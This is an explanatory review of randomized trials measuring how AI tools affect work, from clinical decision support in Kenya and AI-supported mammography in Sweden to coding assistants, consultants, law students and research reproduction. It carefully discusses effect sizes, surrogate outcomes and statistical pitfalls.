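In the real trial, estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that is the adjusted figure. Before adjustment, the AI arm had slightly more failures.

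The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but there could easily be a smaller one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

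### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

Earlier in 2025, Penda and OpenAI had studied an almost identical tool. Penda randomly assigned the clinical officers within each of 15 clinics to work with or without it, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The panel found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

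The table compares the results of this quality study with those of the later trial, starting with the written record and ending with the most serious events. The trial results are odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Study | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors in the record | Quality study | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors in the record | Quality study | 13% fewer |
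| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | Trial | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Correct antibiotic use for fever | Trial | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Not feeling better at the 8-day call | Quality study | 3.8% against 4.3%, not significant |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Trial | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalization | Trial | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Researchers measure errors in the record as a surrogate outcome, in place of patients' health, because errors are more common and show up sooner. Judging from the figures reported by Korom and colleagues, graders found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet only 4.3% of the patients reached by phone in that arm said they were not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently made no difference that patients noticed within eight days.

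A reduction in errors can be hard to detect in patients' health. Suppose 1,000 visits without the tool contain 550 treatment errors, and the tool prevents 13% of them, or about 72. If one error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool prevents one or two failures out of roughly 20. A trial with 9,000 patients would almost certainly be too small to detect that difference.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Graders saw only the notes, and AI Consult works by finding faults in the notes. An officer who gets a warning about a missing temperature can type one in, and officers in the trial could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record. When GPT-4.1 did the grading in the quality study, it found 22% fewer treatment errors, while physicians found 13% fewer. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 and AI Consult, which uses a related model, apply similar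 standards for a good note.

Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever or of malaria drugs, or in starting treatment for high blood pressure, but each comparison involved fairly few patients. Across all patients, antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI arm, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run. This suggests that some prescriptions changed, although the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

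### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support comes from a different kind of tool, a program called Transpara that scores each mammography examination from 1 to 10 and helps radiologists detect suspicious findings. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in the AI arm, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

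According to Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control arm, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that women are better off, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

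The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, with the limit set at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just within that limit, a result statisticians call non-inferiority. These numbers don't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The Kenyan result is about as precise as MASAI's. MASAI's rates imply roughly 175 interval cancers, fewer than the 196 treatment failures in Kenya, and the two confidence intervals are similar in width. In Sweden, it was enough for screening with AI to do no worse, because the AI also reduced the reading by 44%. AI Consult did not shorten consultations, which had a median length of 11 minutes in both arms, so the case for it depends mostly on better care. The researchers in Kenya also set no non-inferiority margin in advance, so they can't claim non-inferiority.

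In MASAI, AI support led to about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval, which The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives as 0.70 fewer, is half the number of extra detections. The other extra detections may include cancers that the next screening round would have caught, perhaps at a later stage, and cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm.

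Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The same uncertainty applies to this rise, because most of it comes from the extra detections and overdiagnosis would inflate it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both arms. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so even interval cancers are partly a surrogate outcome.

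Several differences could explain why AI support did better in Sweden than in Kenya. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides whether a woman needs further tests for one disease, while AI Consult had to comment on everything from fevers to high blood pressure. MASAI also used a single version of its software, which scores mammograms on a fixed scale. Language models are less consistent, and Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case.

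The Swedish researchers also redesigned the work. The AI score determined how many radiologists read each examination, so the saving in labour did not depend on anyone taking the program's advice. At Penda, the officer's job stayed the same, and the tool could help only if she acted on its advice. Because the trials differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters most.

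### When a trial finds no difference

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the AI had nothing to add. That fits the trial of Prof. Valmed, where the tool alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, no more often than physicians using their usual resources. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, and the trial was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

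AI Consult's advice was usually good, but officers often did not follow it fully. The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified 72% of the time.

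A benefit is much harder to detect when clinicians don't follow the advice. Suppose that following AI Consult cuts the treatment failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%. If officers follow it for only half of their patients, the rate in the AI arm falls only to 1.8%. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 35,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%, and about 146,000 for a fall to 1.8%. It needs even more if it randomizes clinicians instead of patients. Spillover between officers at the same clinic could have further shrunk the difference between the arms.

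Penda had seen this problem in the quality study. In its first month, officers with AI Consult left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as officers who never saw them. Managers then offered coaching and told each officer how she ranked against her colleagues, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Agweyu and colleagues added neither because they wanted to know how the tool performs in routine care. Their result is a fair estimate for a clinic that only installs the tool, so a clinic that also coaches its staff might see more benefit.

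The trial may also have measured the wrong outcome. Treating high blood pressure prevents harm over years, and the researchers acknowledge that 14 days may have been too short. They say it is unclear what the main outcome should be for a tool that covers all of primary care, since measures for any one disease capture little of the tool's value and deaths are too rare to use. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one would probably have recorded no treatment failure.

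## What have trials with programmers found?

Programming is easier to measure than medical care, because developers' tools log every change and automated tests can check whether a program works. The first randomized trials of coding assistants, in 2022 and 2023, found that developers worked faster or produced more with AI. In the best-known trial since then, run in early 2025, experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time.

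### GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023

GitHub Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code while a developer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested it in May and June 2022, when it ran on OpenAI's Codex model. They hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without it. Everyone had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript and could see the twelve tests it had to pass. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed.

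Participants took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages cover only the 35 people in each arm who finished. More people dropped out of the control arm, so if the slowest programmers were the most likely to give up, the trial understated the benefit. But writing a small web server is a common exercise, and Codex's training data probably included many similar programs.

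A later trial at Google used a task closer to the company's real work. According to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), the 96 engineers were about 21% faster with AI, but the result was less certain once the researchers controlled for other factors.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, the companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague usually reviews. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a confidence interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft,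 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

The 26% is an estimate for developers who took up Copilot, and many did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. The intention-to-treat estimate there, which also counts developers who ignored the offer, was a 3.9% increase over the first 29 weeks, and chance could easily explain it.

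Economists estimate the effect of using Copilot by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in uptake between the arms. Over those 29 weeks, the offer raised average use of Copilot by about 17.6 percentage points, so the implied effect on users is 3.9 / 0.176, or about 22%. This is valid if the offer made no difference to developers who ignored it. The division also multiplies the margin of error by nearly six, which is why a trial with thousands of developers gave such imprecise results. Cui and colleagues reduced the imprecision by giving more weight to weeks when uptake differed most between the arms.

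### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI helps skilled developers on real projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

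Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks averaged two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes after a colleague's review.

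On average, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. But the coin flips had happened to put slightly harder tasks in that arm, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression to compare tasks of similar difficulty:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, β represents a proportional difference in time. For example, a β of 0.174 means tasks took e^0.174 = 1.19 times as long with AI. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. Including the forecasts therefore reduces noise without introducing bias.

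With this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

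The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Participants in the 2022 Copilot trial underestimated the benefit instead, guessing that Copilot made them 35% more productive when it had cut their time by more than half. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

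### Why were they slower?

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it should not have slowed them down if they had known when to use it. Becker and colleagues therefore favour overoptimism as one explanation for the slowdown. They examined 21 possible factors and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test any single factor reliably.

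The AI's suggestions were often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and most said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. Screen recordings showed that, on tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The projects were also large and had unwritten conventions. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code.

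The developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add. The slowdown was greater on tasks they rated as familiar. One developer estimated that an unfamiliar task would have taken three more hours without AI.

Becker and colleagues found little sign that developers had broken the rules. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings where it was not allowed. The models were also current for the time. It is less clear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time, but that difference could be due to chance, and more code is not necessarily more useful.

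Some developers may also have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. Easier work would explain why they liked the tool, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

### Objections to the METR trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. Comparing each developer's work with and without AI helps, but another sixteen might have had different results. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this in one of their checks, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval started at only 2%, so a small widening would be enough to include zero.

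The trial is even less informative about any one person. Ruby, a participant who works on the code for the online forum LessWrong, wrote about the experience in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. Ruby's individual result was compatible with anything from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

Many critics suspected that the developers had not learned to use Cursor properly, since only 44% had used it before. METR gave them basic training, and the slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier experience. It also did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI, but a second developer later told METR that they had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including that developer's tasks brought the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to about zero. With only two such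 developers, the trial provides weak evidence about whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

The developers' reported times are a smaller concern, because for tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on those times and 25% based on the length of the recordings.

A LessWrong commenter objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. METR had considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but thought developers might then split their tasks or lower their standards. Developers were paid hourly with or without AI, so the pay would distort the comparison only if it made them dawdle more when they had AI. Ruby, one of the developers, denied deliberately working slowly and said the money went to their employer anyway.

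A more serious problem is that some tasks were left out of the trial. Ruby reported holding back some important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and finding large open-ended projects hard to fit into the trial. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submitted, so if AI helps most with the kinds of tasks left out, the trial missed some of its benefit.

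Ruby also described looking at social media while waiting for the AI, then staying there long after it had finished. Ruby said this happened less during the trial, but in the recordings, developers were idle for somewhat more of the time when AI was allowed.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Developers | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One set task | 56% less time |
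| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers | Ordinary work | 26% more pull requests among users |
| Google | 96 engineers | One set task | About 21% faster |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 tasks they chose | 19% more time |

The age of the tools cannot explain the pattern by itself. METR's developers were the only group that AI slowed down, even though they had much more capable models than the Copilot users of 2022. But they also had to fit each change into a million lines of existing open-source code and get it past a demanding reviewer, whereas a freelancer writing a small web server starts almost from nothing and only has to pass the tests.

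Experience probably matters too. At Microsoft, developers with shorter tenure increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, while those with longer tenure increased theirs by 8% to 13%. The gap could be due to chance, but it fits METR's finding that AI helped less on familiar tasks.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Suppose a developer adds ten features a month, each as one pull request. If she gets Copilot and starts splitting two of them into two pull requests each, her count rises by 20% although she has built nothing more. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before the coin flip. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but they could not verify that Copilot left it unchanged.

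Timing a fixed task has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure the value of extra work. A developer who uses AI to write tests she would otherwise have skipped may take longer but produce something better. METR (2026) has since begun asking developers separately about speed and the value of what they produce.

METR measured the 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025. Ruby wrote soon afterwards that newer models could do far more with less guidance. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. In a second trial in late 2025, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval included zero and many developers had refused to work without AI.

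There is still little randomized evidence on newer coding agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. In January 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) described studies of agents as few, with mixed results. Two small comparisons since then have also had conflicting results. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people with AI assistants completed more of a 25-minute programming task than 14 people without them. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a handful of robotics developers finished only 3 of 12 tasks in time with an agent on the first day, and on every task they took at least as long as colleagues without one. Neither is large enough to update METR's estimate.

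### From faster coding to released software

Companies buy coding agents to get more or better software, and writing code is only one step in producing it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied software production at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, which tracks engineering teams' work. Their study is observational because the firms chose when to adopt AI.

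Chen and Stratton compared the change at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. If pull requests rose by 35% in the first group and 12% in the second, for instance, the estimated effect of AI would be 23 percentage points. This method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took. That is plausible, but a firm could also have hired better managers or reorganized its teams when it bought an agent.

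After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks that resulted in finished, working software rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether larger tasks were hiding a real gain, Chen and Stratton estimated how long each finished task would take an engineer and found no change.

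They attribute the gap to code review. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. The French news report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* puts the increase in review times at 49%. As a hypothetical example, a feature might take ten days from start to release, with four days spent on coding, two on review and four on everything else. If AI cuts coding time by 30%, it saves 1.2 days. If review then takes 49% longer, that adds almost a full day, so the feature comes out only about five hours sooner.

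Other observational studies find that the gains shrink before release, though they don't always disappear. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Releases to popular app stores also increased, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

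The evidence on review is less consistent. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in projects where agents were active and found that reviews became faster and less detailed. The same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Agents may therefore strain reviewers in companies more than in the projects Awan studied.

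Randomizing individual developers could hide a review bottleneck or even make it look like a benefit. Suppose two colleagues each complete ten changes a week and review each other's work. One gets an AI agent and completes 13, while the other spends so much time reviewing them that she completes only eight. Comparing the two suggests that AI raises output by 63%, but their combined output has risen from 20 changes to 21, or 5%. To measure this spillover, researchers would have to randomize whole teams and count the software each team releases.

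## What have trials with consultants, lawyers and other analysts found?

Researchers can't test a market analysis or a legal memo by running it, as they can with code, so they usually ask people to grade it, and good writing may impress graders even when the reasoning is wrong. In the best-known trial of this kind, consultants with GPT-4 were more likely to recommend the wrong strategy than those without it, yet graders found their recommendations more persuasive.

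### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers first described the trial in a working paper in September 2023. All the consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. The consultants' performance could affect their bonuses.

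About half the consultants, 385, worked on 18 tasks for developing a new shoe, including proposing ideas for an underserved sport, dividing the footwear market into segments and drafting a press release. Business students graded their answers from 1 to 10. The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that had a correct answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

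| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average grade | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Case: grade for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got grades 30% to 34% higher. Those who had done worse on the first task gained the most.

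The percentage gain in quality depends on the grader. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, it gave the unaided consultants 7.1 on average instead of 4.4. The gain from AI was similar in points, but only 17% to 19% because the baseline was higher. Comparing the gain with the differences between consultants is a better way to judge its size. The grades given by students rose by at least 1.3 points, more than twice the standard deviation within any arm, which is a very large effect.

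### A case designed to defeat GPT-4

In the business case, consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which brand had the most potential for growth. Dell'Acqua and colleagues developed the case with BCG, modeling it on those the firm uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested and revised the case several times and made sure that GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews.

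Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand than consultants without it. Those also given a prompting guide did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 got wrong, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4 didn't help. It is more informative that many consultants failed to catch the mistake, even though most of their colleagues solved the case without AI. But how many people miss a mistake depends on how well hidden it is, and the trial used only one case. With 373 consultants, the estimate for that case is fairly precise, but adding more consultants would not show what happens on a different one.

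The trial also can't show how often consultants meet such problems. If one in 20 client questions had a similar trap and AI made no difference to the others, consultants using AI would get about one fewer right per 100. If one in four did, they would get about five fewer right. Nor can the trial show how often AI would bring similar gains, because the researchers picked the shoe project after checking that GPT-4 did well on that kind of work.

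Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they rely on a single case to argue that AI has a "jagged frontier", meaning that it can do some tasks well and fail at others that seem equally hard to people. They also expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and a current model might well use the clues in the interviews to solve the case. A firm that wanted to repeat the trial would have to find cases that its current model gets wrong.

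### Law students with two AI tools

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early trial with law students, found that GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal technology company vLex, retrieves legal sources and uses them to write its answers.

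According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 127 students each completed six tasks, such as emailing a client, analysing a complaint and drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations. The table gives the working paper's results, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

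| Outcome | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graded quality, on four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases | 11 | 3 |

Neither tool improved the quality of the contract, a non-disclosure agreement. Students produced 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI. Students without AI produced about as many as those with Vincent AI. Hallucinations were uncommon with both tools, since each was used for roughly 254 assignments. If each hallucination had been equally likely to occur with either tool, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that Vincent AI was safer, but one careless student could have produced several of the 11 hallucinations.

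Schwarcz and colleagues also report that the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the tasks. The working paper had given wider ranges, up to 140% for o1-preview. Figures like these can make moderate gains look large because they combine quality and speed. If a student's grade rises by 20% and she takes 25% less time, her grade per minute rises by 60% (1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6). Grade per minute can also rise when work gets faster but worse, and a client who needs one sound contract can't use several worse ones instead.

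Quality improved mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three tasks. Students with o1-preview were more accurate when analysing a single document they had been given, but otherwise neither tool clearly improved accuracy. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* notes that Vincent AI made students' work less accurate on one task.

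### Grading without an answer key

A client may assume that the advice in a clear, well-organized memo is sound. In the BCG case, the researchers knew the right answer, and people who did not know it graded the consultants' answers separately for coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence, and GPT-4 raised the grade by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong answers written with GPT-4 therefore scored roughly 7 for coherence, compared with an average of 6.0 for correct answers written without it.

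This comparison is less reliable than the main result. Only about 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, and they may have been weaker than the larger group who chose wrong with AI. The graders had been told to judge the argument, so giving a wrong answer a high grade was not a mistake. But in a trial that collected only those grades, AI would have appeared to improve the consultants' advice.

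In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' shoe project, business students, GPT-4 and footwear designers all preferred the work done with AI, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for spelling and grammar. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that AI-written text did not systematically mislead the graders. The agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one group explains the result. But all three could share a preference for fluent writing, so their agreement can't establish that the shoes would sell.

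Experts' preferences have the same weakness. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), law professors compared AI answers with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the professors judged which answer was better for students, but nobody checked the answers against a known standard.

Using an AI grader makes grading cheaper but doesn't supply the missing standard for judging answers. In the BCG case, GPT-4 and human graders agreed more than 97% of the time on whether the recommendation was correct. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), an AI judge and human graders scored 60 examples with the same rubric, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.34. On average the two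 differed by just 0.75 points out of 10, so the AI judge might still be adequate for estimating a rough average, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two similar answers is better.

Researchers can sometimes build an answer key by dividing a judgement into smaller questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) did this for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. A court should grant such a claim only if it meets certain requirements, such as evidence of who owns the debt. Three trained law students independently checked each case against seven requirements, and the majority view became the key.

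In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without one. The assistant quoted the passages behind each recommendation so that students could check it. The accuracy gain means more than a higher grade for clarity would, because the students had to reach the right conclusion on each requirement.

The answer key still has errors. On whether the paperwork supported the amount owed, annotators agreed 92% of the time, but nearly all cases met that requirement, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

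κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced 84% agreement. Taking the majority view helps if annotators make independent mistakes. If three people are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Taking the majority view helps much less if they all misread the same instruction.

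### Forecasters and financial analysts

Researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They often use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score is often multiplied by 100, and on that scale a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 4 if it happens and 64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 25.

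The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. Good advice may therefore not be the only reason AI helps. Talking to an assistant might also make people consider a question for longer or think of reasons they had missed. The study did not separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by adding an arm in which people discuss the question with a chatbot that gives no forecast.

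*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) assigned 26 three-person teams to forecast either on their own or with one of four language models. It concluded that people's abilities predicted accuracy and the models' benchmark scores did not. That fits the weak link between benchmarks and benefits in other fields, but only 14 teams had AI, with three or four teams per model. The results may also be less certain than reported, because the analysis counts teammates as separate data points.

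Evidence from working analysts is less encouraging. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) compared financial analysts' reports from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI tool. Analysts' forecasts became less accurate in reports that used FactSet, while a machine-learning model's forecasts from essentially the same information did not. One interpretation is that analysts had more material than they could pay attention to. However, the analysts were not randomly assigned to use FactSet, and other studies have found that AI improves analysts' accuracy.

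### Reproducing published research

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and found that the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. They then ran a trial to measure how much an agent would help people with the same kind of work.

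One trial used one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Five people each tried to reproduce ten of these results, five with an AI agent's help and five without it, making 50 sessions in total. The agent was OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. In the sessions without it, participants could search the web but could not use generative AI.

Nadgir and colleagues estimated that sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, after adjusting for differences between papers and between people. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. These participants had a newer model, unfamiliar code and a specific number to reproduce, unlike METR's developers, who had been slower with AI.

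The same agent had solved 38 of the 39 benchmark tasks, but it needed human help in 6 of its 25 sessions in the trial. In the other 19, the participant only had to start it. The trial measured how long each session lasted, but people can do other work while an agent runs, so the agent may have saved more of their working time than the trial measured.

Nadgir and colleagues had no independent answer key, since the published results could be wrong. For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published figure. For the other two, it is hard to tell whether the participants or the papers were wrong.

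### How a time limit biases the estimate

Participants had to stop after three hours. They reached the limit in 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent and in none of the sessions with it. Those five times are right-censored, which means the work would have taken longer than three hours, but nobody knows how much longer. Nadgir and colleagues recorded them as three hours, which makes the agent look less useful than it was. In this invented example, the agent halves the time needed for every paper.

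| Paper | Minutes needed without agent | Minutes recorded without agent | Minutes with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| C | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| D | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| E | 300 | 180 | 150 |

The recorded time for paper E is only 1.2 times as long without the agent, so comparing average logarithms, as the trial did, would give an overall ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. Leaving out the unfinished session would lower the ratio further, to 1.6, because it removes the slowest session from only one arm. The medians, 120 and 60 minutes, still give the correct ratio. Researchers can also use survival models, which treat the unfinished session as lasting at least 180 minutes.

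If the five unfinished sessions in the real trial would each have taken six hours, the estimate would rise from 2.11 to roughly 2.4. The method understates the benefit here because only people without the agent ran out of time. It would exaggerate the benefit if people with AI reached the limit more often.

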